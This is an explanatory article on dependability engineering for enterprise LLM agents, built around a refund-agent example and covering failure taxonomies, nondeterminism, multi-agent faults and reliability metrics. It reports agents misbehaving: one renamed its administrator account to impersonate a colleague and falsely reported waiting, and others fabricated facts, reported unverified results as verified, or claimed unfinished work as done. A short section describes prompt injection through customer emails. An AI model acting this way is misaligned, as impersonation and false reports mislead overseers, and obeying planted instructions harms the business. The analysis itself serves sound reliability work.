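# Dependability engineering for LLM agents in enterprise systems

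## What is an enterprise agent, and what does it mean for one to be dependable?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text in small pieces, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution that depends on the text before it. On its own, it changes nothing outside the conversation. An enterprise agent is an LLM that a company has connected to its own systems and runs in a loop, so that the model's text can trigger a refund, a change to a customer record or an edit to production software.

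Dependability engineering, which is much older than LLM agents, is the discipline of building systems that people can justifiably trust even though parts of them fail. It has been applied to telephone exchanges, airliners and space probes. Companies that delegate work to agents face the same problem with a new kind of part, and so far most supervise the agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains. In that study, 68% of the systems run at most ten steps before intervention, and 74% rely mainly on human evaluation.

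### How an agent works

The agent framework, or "harness", is the ordinary software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness's basic cycle is common to agents in general.

The framework assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. Software converts this text into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model samples new tokens, and the software converts them back into text. The result is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The framework, not the model, executes the call, then appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user.

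Several features of this loop strongly affect dependability. The model samples its output, so the same prompt can lead to different tool calls on different runs. The prompt is also the agent's working memory, and Codex resends the whole conversation with every request. Because the prompt has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length, which can lose details. Finally, the loop ends on a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The framework treats this message as the end of the work, but the model samples it like any other text, so it is not evidence that the file exists.

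Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting agents to other systems. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, but tools from MCP servers run outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

### A refund agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's email, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, pays the refund through the payment provider's API (the interface programs use to send the provider requests), updates the ledger and writes to the customer. The shop can repeat the lookup as often as it likes, but the agent has no control over the payment or the message once it has sent them.

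Wang and colleagues specify a task as an outcome *G* that must hold at the end, invariants *I* that must hold where they apply, a set *A* of authorized actions and a resource budget *B*. For a refund, *G* might be that the customer has received the right sum and the ledger shows it. *I* would include the rule that no order is refunded twice, *A* might allow payments up to €200 but no edits to customer accounts, and *B* might be five minutes. Task completion means only that *G* holds. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action lies in *A* and that the invariants hold. An agent that pays the right sum after raising its own payment limit has completed the task but did not comply with policy, so the shop should count the run as a failure. A specification can also permit safe termination, where the agent stops or passes the case to a person.

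### What "dependable" means

Agent researchers now borrow vocabulary from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which consolidated an effort that a joint committee had begun in 1980. It defines a system's service as its behavior as its users perceive it, and a user can be another system. The refund agent therefore serves the payment provider and the ledger as well as the customer.

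"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". A month without a wrong refund isn't enough to justify trust in an agent, because it may be luck. Under the paper's alternate definition, a system is dependable if it can keep its failures from exceeding an acceptable frequency and severity. Real systems do fail, so a shop that uses an agent to issue refunds has to state how many wrong refunds, and of what size, it will accept before anyone can judge whether the agent is dependable.

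Dependability has several attributes:

| Attribute | Definition | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | readiness for correct service | it can process an email when one arrives |
| Reliability | continuity of correct service | refund after refund comes out right |
| Safety | absence of catastrophic consequences for users and environment | it cannot drain the shop's account |
| Integrity | absence of improper alterations of the system's state | every ledger entry matches a payment |
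| Maintainability | ability to undergo modifications and repairs | staff can change the policy without breaking the rest |

The attributes of dependability can conflict. For example, an agent that stops at the slightest doubt is safe but rarely available. Papers on agents often use "reliability" to mean all of these attributes together, which hides such conflicts.

Avižienis and colleagues also define trust as accepted dependence. They measure system A's "perhaps unthinking or unwilling" trust in system B by the extent to which A lacks means of tolerating B's failures. By that measure, a framework that forwards every payment call without checking it trusts the model completely, whether or not anyone at the shop decided that it should.

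Engineers have four means of attaining dependability. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system, for example by using a payment tool that accepts only an order number and an amount. Fault tolerance avoids service failures when faults are present. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults, mostly through testing and repair. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and their likely effects. Because people do all of this work imperfectly, Avižienis and colleagues argue for combining the four.

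### From fault to failure

A failure occurs when the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years before some input activates it. An error can stay latent, meaning undetected, and many errors disappear without reaching a user. When a component fails, its failure is a fault in the system that contains it.

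Suppose a customer bought two lamps at €45 each and returns one. The order database supplies a record with a unit price of 45 and an order total of 90, and the model produces a payment call for €90 instead of €45. The model, as a component, has failed. Its failure is a fault in the agent, and the resulting error is the figure 90, which is now in the prompt as the amount owed. The call is well formed and below the €200 limit, so the framework sends it, and the provider pays and reports success. The error has now crossed the service interface and become a failure. The agent then copies 90 into the ledger, so a nightly comparison of ledger and payments shows no discrepancy. The agent's failure is in turn an external fault for the shop's accounting system, where the chain from fault to error to failure starts again.

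People can reasonably disagree about what the fault was. One engineer will blame the model's misreading. Another will blame the prompt's instruction to "refund the order amount", which was harmless as long as customers sent back whole orders and became active with the first partial return. A third will blame the payment tool for not checking the refund against the returned items. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell write in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* that the cause varies with the viewpoint, and that the concept of a fault serves to stop an endless regress of causes. The choice still matters because it determines what the shop repairs.

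A recorded run that Wang and colleagues analyze has the same structure. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. They place the fault in the step where the agent chose to rename an account rather than search the directory. The error was the false entry in the agent's working state that Alex had received the question. The failure was that the run ended after 22 minutes without the agent having copied the repository, and with its account still named "Alex Turner".

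### How services fail, and for how long

A failure can be a content failure, where the information is wrong, or a timing failure, where it arrives too early, too late or never. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to the exchange between agent and tool. An order lookup that returns another customer's order is a content failure. A payment request that never gets an answer is a timing failure, and it is hard to handle because the money may or may not have moved. In both cases, the tool server's failure is an external fault to the agent.

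Failures also differ in whether they come with a warning. In the 2004 taxonomy, a "silent failure" is the absence of any service at all, while a wrong result without a warning is an "unsignaled failure". In discussions of agents, however, "silent failure" usually means a wrong result without a warning, which is the sense that matters for refunds. The €90 payment was a silent failure in this sense because every system involved reported success. LLMs are prone to errors of this kind.

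Failures also differ in persistence. Iannillo and colleagues call a failure permanent if it recurs on every call until someone corrects the cause, transient if it soon passes without intervention, and intermittent if faulty and correct behavior alternate in bursts. An expired access key causes a permanent failure, a dropped connection a transient one, and a server that fails whenever load rises an intermittent one. Avižienis and colleagues had earlier used "intermittent" slightly differently, to group transient physical faults with design faults that engineers cannot reliably reproduce. Persistence determines whether the simplest remedy, retrying, will help. It works well after a dropped connection but is useless against an expired key.

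### The stages of fault tolerance

Fault tolerance begins with detecting errors, either while the service runs or while it is paused. Avižienis and colleagues divide the recovery that follows into error handling, which removes the error from the system's state, and fault handling, which keeps the fault from becoming active again.

Error handling takes three forms. Rollback returns the system to a checkpoint, a state it saved before detecting the error. Rollforward moves it to a new state without the error. Compensation uses redundancy in the erroneous state to eliminate the error, as when two good copies override a bad one. In business software, "compensation" instead means a new action that offsets an irreversible earlier one, and this meaning matters more for agents. If the framework detects the €90 before it sends the payment, it can roll back the prompt and query the model again. After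 the payment, restoring a checkpoint can't recover the money, so the shop needs a compensating charge of €45.

Fault handling has four steps. Diagnosis identifies the cause and its location, isolation takes the faulty component out of service, reconfiguration brings in a spare or reassigns the work, and reinitialization checks and records the new arrangement. In the shop, this might mean tracing the €90 to the ambiguous instruction, suspending automatic refunds for partial returns, sending those cases to staff, and updating the records the framework uses to route each case.

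Without fault handling, the next partial return triggers the same error. Some evidence of how often this would happen with agents comes from Wang and colleagues, who had an LLM annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems under a written protocol. The LLM judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. The agents were not rerun to confirm these judgments, so the numbers are a rough guide.

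### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The refund system may still be dependable even though its LLM makes unpredictable errors. Engineers have long worked with unreliable parts. Avižienis and colleagues quote Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 that the surest check on a calculation is to give it to "separate and independent computers" (people, at that date), and that the check is even better if they use different methods. The first electronic computers had rather unreliable components, so their builders used error-correcting codes, duplicate units whose outputs they compared, and triplicate units with voting.

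von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, gave this practice a theory. He treated error as "an essential part of the process", on a par with the intended logic of the machine. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in lecture slides under the same title, summarize the result: with enough redundancy, a designer can drive the system's probability of error towards zero although every component sometimes errs. The simplest case is a majority vote among three units that each err with probability *p*. The vote goes wrong when at least two of them err, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.01 that is about 3 in 10,000, a thirty-fold improvement, provided that the errors are independent and the voter itself works.

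Recovery alone can also make an agent more dependable, even if errors enter at the same rate. Wang and colleagues show this with a small model that uses illustrative parameters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also offers a 25% chance of clearing an existing error, about 60% survive.

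The software around the model can also make a run fail on its own. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of a public collection of failed agent runs. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the collection, they found that a model provider's content filter had crashed the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those 26, the framework then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, a fault that a better model would not have fixed. The people who labeled the collection blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25.

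Redundancy and checking rely on assumptions that may be false. Identical hardware units help because physical parts tend to fail independently, but identical copies of a program share its design faults, so Avižienis and colleagues call for separate designs where reproducible design faults are a concern. A check's coverage is the probability that it works given that an error has occurred. If the model gets one amount in a hundred wrong, a check that catches 99% of wrong amounts leaves one wrong payment in 10,000, while a check that catches half leaves one in 200. Coverage also depends on the kind of error. A rule that no refund may exceed the order total would stop many absurd payments, but it would have let the €90 through.

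## How do LLM components fail differently from ordinary software?

### Wrong content where a program would crash

An ordinary program usually stops when it lacks a value it needs. If a customer's email contains no order number, a conventional refund program raises an error, and someone at the shop finds the case in a queue the next morning. Avižienis and colleagues call a system "fail-halt" if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting. Engineers value this property because a halt is easy to notice.

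An LLM rarely halts when it lacks information. It computes a probability for every possible next token whatever the prompt contains, so an agent without an order number can still produce a lookup with a plausible one. If that number belongs to another customer's order, the lookup succeeds and the agent continues. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) attributes such fabrications to models maximizing the likelihood of text rather than its truth. Vinay adds that fluent text makes checks less effective, because people and downstream software take a confident tone as a sign that the content is correct. The paper describes 15 failure modes and draws its evidence from other people's studies.

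Wang and colleagues used an LLM to annotate 95 failed runs and attributed 25 of them to a fabrication. Agents asserted facts they had never looked up, or passed placeholder text such as "path_to_local_copy" to a tool that then reported success. Fabrications started 39% of the failures in one agent framework and 7% in another, so the rate is probably not a fixed property of language models.

Ordinary software and LLMs can both be wrong without crashing, but an LLM's errors can be harder to reproduce. A rounding bug in a tax calculation may go unnoticed for years, but it usually gives the same wrong answer for the same figures, so a tester who has seen it once can trigger it again. An LLM may not repeat its error when given the same input.

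### Different outputs for the same input

The refund agent may pay €45 in response to an email today and €90 in response to an identical email tomorrow. The obvious reason is sampling, in which the model chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why the output still varies in practice even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token.

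The explanation starts with rounding. Computers do a model's arithmetic in floating point, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Each addition can round its result, so the order of additions can change the total. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

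The order changes mainly because the server handles requests in batches of varying size. It processes many users' requests together to save time, and its arithmetic routines, known as kernels, split up their sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the refund agent's output can depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the order changes because the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main cause. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical to the last bit each time.

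Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. The lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

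This remedy slows the model down. In the lab's timing test, on a smaller model, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *CoRun* (2026) reports throughput losses of up to 74%. More recently, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a time per output token of 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. The slowdown is shrinking, but according to *BlockLock* (2026), serving systems in practice still do not give reproducible output. A company that rents its model through an API depends on the provider to offer it.

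Caching can change answers even without batching. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), each request ran alone, but answers could still change depending on whether the server reused stored computation from an earlier prompt. Agents are especially exposed because they resend a growing conversation at every step, and this is where such caching saves the most computation. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this variation because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a seed controls only the sampling.

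Reproducible output would let an engineer replay the refund agent's failed case and watch the error happen, but it would not make the agent correct. If the agent misreads partial returns, it would pay €90 every time. Replaying the case would also require exactly the same prompt, and an agent's prompt usually contains dates, order records and tool results that differ from one case to the next.

### Wording and length

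Every customer who picks "return one item" from the menu on a conventional refund form gives the program the same input. Customers can word the same request in many ways by email, and the model computes its output from the exact tokens, with no separate step that first reduces equivalent sentences to one standard request. Vinay reports that small changes in phrasing, format or order can markedly change a model's behavior even when the meaning stays the same. For example, the model might refund the correct amount for "I'm sending one lamp back" but the order total for "Please refund order 1182, one lamp didn't suit." Testing one phrasing reveals little about the others, so researchers now score agents on reworded tasks as well as repeated ones, for example in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

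Some emails are ambiguous even to a careful reader. If a customer with two open orders writes "cancel the other one", a clerk would ask which one. A model often picks one interpretation and continues, and the resulting refund looks like a reasoning error although the problem began with the ambiguous request. Wang and colleagues' annotator recorded a failure to ask for clarification in 12 of the 95 failed runs.

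An ordinary program that runs out of memory tends to crash, but an agent that runs out of context carries on with less information. Suppose a customer dispute reaches sixty messages and the framework shortens the conversation to make room. If the shorter version keeps the complaint but drops the record of a refund already paid, the agent may pay it again. No error message appears, because the model no longer has that record and the framework has worked as intended.

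Vinay also reports that models become more likely to overlook or misread information as the input nears the limit of the context window, even before any text is lost. The shop can guard against lost text by keeping its list of past refunds in a database and checking it before every payment. This helps little if the model misreads the result in a very long prompt, and giving the model less text would work better in that case. Vinay gives no measurements of either effect, so the paper can't be used to set a limit on prompt length.

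### False reports, loops and early stops

A conventional payment program reports success because a function returned a success code. An agent's report is only sampled text, so the agent may tell a customer that the shop has paid a refund even when the payment provider responded that it had queued the refund for review.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a verifying agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified. In 68 of the 95 failed runs in their sample, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. An agent acted on that evidence in only seven of the 68 runs, and in 19 an agent mentioned it but continued unchanged. The risk of invented results is particularly high after a tool returns an error, when the agent has no real result to report.

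Agents also get stuck repeating failed steps. The basic loop doesn't measure progress, and after a few failures the prompt is full of examples of the same attempt. Given a mistyped order number, the refund agent may search for it over and over. Wang and colleagues' annotator found repeated steps in 33 runs. Some frameworks detected the loop and made a new plan, but the plan typically changed the next action without correcting the false belief behind it, so the loop returned in another form.

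Runaway loops and unlimited retries also occur in production. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalog of 63 documented incidents in deployed agents that includes both. The catalog cannot give a failure rate because it omits successful runs.

The opposite failure is stopping too soon. The refund agent might pay the customer and then end the run by writing a message before it has updated the ledger. The annotator recorded premature stopping in 22 of the 95 runs. A step limit or a timer will end a loop, as it would in any program. An early stop is harder to catch because it looks like normal completion, so the framework needs to check something other than the model's text, such as whether a ledger entry matches the payment.

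### Instructions hidden in data

The refund agent's prompt holds the shop's rules and the customer's email in one stream of tokens. Developers have trained the model to follow instructions, so it may also follow those in the email, and labels in the prompt do not reliably prevent this. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by planting text for the agent to read. A dishonest customer might include a passage in the email instructing the agent to increase the refund. The text could also reach the agent through an order note or a web page.

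Prompt injection fits well into the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, which classifies an attack as a malicious external fault. Such a fault can do harm only through a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets it in. In prompt injection, the vulnerability is the application's mixing of untrusted text with instructions. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers addressed it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. LLMs have no equally strict separation between instructions and data.

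Failure rates measured on ordinary inputs also don't predict how often an agent will fail under prompt injection. A shop may find that its agent mishandles one honest email in a thousand, but an attacker can keep trying until a message works and then send it again. A second copy of the same model is a poor safeguard, because a message that misleads one copy will often mislead the other.

### Failures between agents

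Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. In the shop, one agent might read the email, another look up the order, a third decide the amount and a fourth check it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, even when one organization controls them all. Information can get lost between agents, or agents can reinforce one another's errors until a false consensus looks like independent confirmation.

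Later studies build on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, more often than on any other failure catalog. Cemri, Pan and colleagues published it in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They read the logs of systems built on seven frameworks and derived 14 failure modes from what they saw, which they sorted into three groups. The first group covers system design and instructions, and includes disobeying the task and repeating steps. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input. The third covers verification, and includes stopping early and checking badly.

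*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports that these groups made up about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures in an early version of its collection, which had a little over 200 logs. The researchers later used an LLM annotator to extend the collection to more than 1,600 logs. The shares depend on which systems and tasks are studied, so a company should not expect the same proportions in its own logs.

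A MAST label describes a symptom that may have several causes. Wang and colleagues assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a garbled handoff between agents, four with a misread observation and two with a faulty brief. If the shop's checking agent approves the €90, it may have misread the order as the first agent did, trusted an invented record, or correctly checked the answer to the wrong request. Telling the checker to be more careful would not fix all of these causes.

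Adding LLM agents to a system doesn't necessarily add checks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from agents that had to estimate probabilities. In one team, mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

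MAST is based on systems whose agents share a workspace. When the shop's agent deals with a courier company's agent, each has private information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures in that setting that have no equivalent in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another has a capability it needs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers agents that deliberate over several rounds, and allows several labels per run because causes often interact. It examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same lapses are harmless.

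### When messages between agents go wrong

Reading logs shows what went wrong but seldom proves why. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately injected faults into messages and compared each run with an undisturbed one. It used 100 tasks in areas such as online shopping, administration and software repair, with three models and three ways of connecting the agents. The faults included messages that never arrived, arrived late, repeated old information, contained altered facts or lacked part of their content. In the main experiment, 15,882 faults reached their targets, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Because the faults were injected, this figure does not show how often messages fail in practice.

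Whether anyone would notice the failure depended on the fault. Among the 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% had continued with no immediate sign of trouble:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message repeated | 10.0% |
| Request never delivered | 2.3% |
| Evidence never delivered, or past its deadline | 0% |

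An incomplete message between LLM agents can be harder to detect than a missing one because it still reads like a complete message. In a shop, for example, the agent that looks up orders might tell the payment agent "two lamps, €90, return approved" and leave out "one lamp only". The payment agent would have no sign that anything was missing. An ordinary software interface with a required field for the returned quantity would reject the message.

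Some of these failures were milder than a wrong refund. In one example that Zhou and colleagues trace, the checking agent accepted a message even though three required pieces of evidence were missing. The final answer was right, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. That may still be a real failure for a company that has to justify its decisions to an auditor.

The way the agents were connected affected success far more than the choice of model. In two of the three arrangements, about 3% of the runs with injected faults succeeded. In the third, the agent that gathered the evidence also sent it directly to the agent that made the final decision, and 53% succeeded. On a matched set of runs, switching to this arrangement turned 19% to 27% of failures into successes, while switching models did so for at most 4.5%. The third arrangement did better because the injected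 faults didn't affect the direct route. In a smaller test where every route was corrupted, all 18 runs failed.

Adding the direct route also raised the share of failures that were silent, from 18.6% when the agents worked in a single sequence to 51.6%. The number of silent failures hardly changed. The direct route mainly removed failures that were easy to notice, so an operator who counts only visible errors would overestimate the improvement.

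### Where the classical vocabulary strains

The taxonomy of faults, errors and failures still describes all these cases, but it is harder to use for repairing a system because engineers may be unable to find the fault. When a conventional program wrongly pays €90, a programmer can usually trace the amount to a line of code and change that line. If a model produced the amount, the immediate cause is a calculation over billions of learned numbers, none of which is wrong in isolation. Engineers then have several candidate faults, such as the prompt or the payment tool, and no clear test for choosing among them.

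Some evidence of the difficulty comes from 88 runs in which Wang and colleagues compared their annotator's choice of step with an existing human label. The two matched in 40 runs, while the annotator chose an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. They differed partly because the annotator looked for the earliest deviation that led to the failure, whereas the people looked for the step whose correction would have saved the run. Both definitions of the fault are reasonable, but they would often lead an engineer to different parts of the log.

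Specifications also cause trouble. An instruction such as "Refund the order amount" tells the agent what to do and is also part of the standard for judging whether the agent did it. Avižienis and colleagues note that specifications can be wrong, that a service may comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to users, and that people may dispute whether a failure has occurred. Such disputes are routine with agents because much of their specification is ordinary prose. For this reason, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves the definition of failure to the user, and notes that some users may count inconsistent answers as a failure in themselves. Faulty instructions started only four of Wang and colleagues' 95 failures, but most of those runs were benchmark questions with a definite answer, and company refund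 policies are rarely so clear.

The hardest problem may be knowing whether a repair has worked. A programmer who repairs a conventional calculation can normally rerun the failed case once to check. Suppose, however, that an LLM agent overpays on one partial return in 50, and the shop adds a sentence to the prompt to fix this. Staff replay 20 partial returns and the agent handles them all correctly. Even if the new sentence had no effect, they would see this result about two times in three, since 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. They would need 149 correct runs before the chance of such a streak without a working fix fell below 5%. The new sentence may also change how the agent handles unrelated emails, and the provider may later replace the model without notice.

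### Are most of these failures familiar ones?

An experienced engineer might object that little of this is new. In every distributed system, messages get lost, data goes stale, programs retry forever and crashes are mistaken for other problems. Iannillo and colleagues apply the classical division into timing and content failures to agents' tool calls unchanged. The content-filter crashes in Wang and colleagues' logs were ordinary software failures that people had mostly blamed on the wrong agent. If the arrangement of the agents matters more than the choice of model, a company might benefit more from hiring a distributed-systems engineer than from waiting for a better model.

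This view explains some of the failures much better than others:

| Failure | Familiar counterpart | What the counterpart leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or late message | dropped packet, timeout | very little |
| Endless loop | infinite loop, uncontrolled retries | each attempt may differ slightly |
| Incomplete message | truncated record | free text still reads well with parts missing |
| Prompt injection | database commands typed into a web form | no strict way to separate instructions from data |
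| Different output for the same input | timing bugs in parallel programs | the answer can depend on other users' traffic |
| Lost context | running out of memory | the agent continues instead of crashing |
| False report of completion | wrong status code | the report is itself generated text |
| Fabricated fact | no close one | a plausible value appears where data is missing |
| Sensitivity to rewording | no close one | equivalent requests get different treatment |

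The objection holds for some entries in the last column. If the shop made its agents send structured records with a required quantity field instead of free text, ordinary software would catch many incomplete messages. It is also an old principle in network design that an application must check the content it receives, because successful delivery does not make the content correct. But the same check would pass a record with a well-formed but wrong value, such as a quantity of 2 instead of 1.

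Whether most agent failures are familiar from ordinary software depends on which agents are studied. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 75 of the 95 failures began when an agent made a wrong decision, fabricated something or misread an observation, which suggests that most are not. But the sample is a poor test because its agents worked in sandboxes and almost never touched a shared system. Refund agents constantly deal with payment providers, ledgers and mail servers, so more of their failures should be the kind found in ordinary software.

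Zhou and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They tested two kinds of protection on 106 runs that had failed because of a communication fault. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates, both standard techniques, rescued 67.9% of the runs. Checking whether the evidence was complete and consistent, and fetching it again if not, rescued the other 32.1%. No run recovered under both. The researchers chose the mix of faults, so the two-to-one ratio would not carry over to a real company. The lack of overlap is more informative, because it means a company with excellent message handling would still have needed the content checks.

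## How reliable are current agents, and how is that measured?

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Developers mostly compare agents by accuracy, the share of test tasks that an agent completes correctly. Suppose the shop tests two refund agents many times on the same 100 cases. Agent A always gets the same 80 cases right and the same 20 wrong. Agent B gets each case right in 80% of runs, and its errors fall on different cases each time. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but they would be very different to operate.

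Staff can work around agent A's failures. If the 20 cases turn out to be partial returns, the shop can send partial returns to a person and leave the rest to the agent. The shop can't set aside a group of cases this way for agent B, because any email may go wrong on any day. However, a second attempt will usually succeed, provided the framework receives a signal that the first one failed.

A measure called pass^k separates the two. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Yao and colleagues used it in 2024 in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. An agent that solves a task with probability *p* solves it *k* times in a row with probability *p*ᵏ. Agent A scores 1 on 80 tasks and 0 on 20, so its pass^5 is 0.80. Agent B scores 0.8⁵ on every task, so its pass^5 is 0.33.

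The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For *k* = 5, agent B scores more than 0.999 and agent A scores 0.80. Pass@k is a sensible measure when someone can pick out the successful attempt, as with code that has to pass a set of tests. A refund agent pays on its first attempt, so pass^k is closer to what the shop's customers experience.

Testers don't know *p* and have to estimate it from a few runs. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, raising 4/5 to the fifth power gives 0.33 as the chance that five runs all succeed, but this method overestimates that chance on average. The standard estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs, chosen from those performed, in which every run succeeded. For four successes in five runs, that share is 6 in 10 for *k* = 2 and zero for *k* = 5.

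pass^k still mixes two properties. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has a pass^5 of 0.50, while one that solves every task 90% of the time has 0.59. The second agent scores higher because it is more capable, although its failures are much harder to anticipate. Measuring consistency separately from capability takes a different formula.

### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is the most detailed attempt so far to measure agent reliability. Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries assess their systems, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

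| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | whether the runs take actions in the same order |
| | Resources | how little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with injected tool faults, relative to normal |
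| | Environment | accuracy with renamed fields and changed formats, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | accuracy on reworded requests, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
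| | Harm severity | how mild the violations are when they occur |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is now the observed success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds exactly half the time. Agent A's outcome consistency is 1, and Agent B's is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

An early preprint of the paper miscalculated outcome consistency. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online version of the results, the old formula overestimated the variation between runs and then set negative scores to zero. Any task on which the runs disagreed at all therefore scored 0, so the preprint's figure was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Anyone quoting this metric should check that the number comes from the final version.

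Even the corrected metric gives agents slightly too high a score when there are few runs, because a few runs can agree by luck. With *K* runs, an agent whose true score is *C* will score *C* + (1 − *C*)/*K* on average. Over five runs, agent B would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. The Princeton group chose to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate the underlying rate. That is defensible, but it means that scores from tests with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

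Fault robustness is accuracy under injected faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The environment and prompt metrics work the same way. Because these are ratios, an agent that rarely succeeds can still get a perfect score if its accuracy doesn't drop further when things go wrong.

The Brier score requires the agent to state its confidence *c* in each result, between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the metric is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)². An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence scores 0.84. An agent with the same success rate that states 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.98. The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to decide which refunds to check, because it is the same for every result.

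Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score, measuring predictability by the Brier score alone. They leave safety out because an average would hide the violations that matter most, which are rare. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, which runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. This score can also mislead on its own. An agent that empties the shop's account in 1% of cases scores 0.99, which is higher than the 0.985 for an agent that commits a minor violation in 6% of cases. They therefore recommend a hard constraint against any deterioration in the safety metrics.

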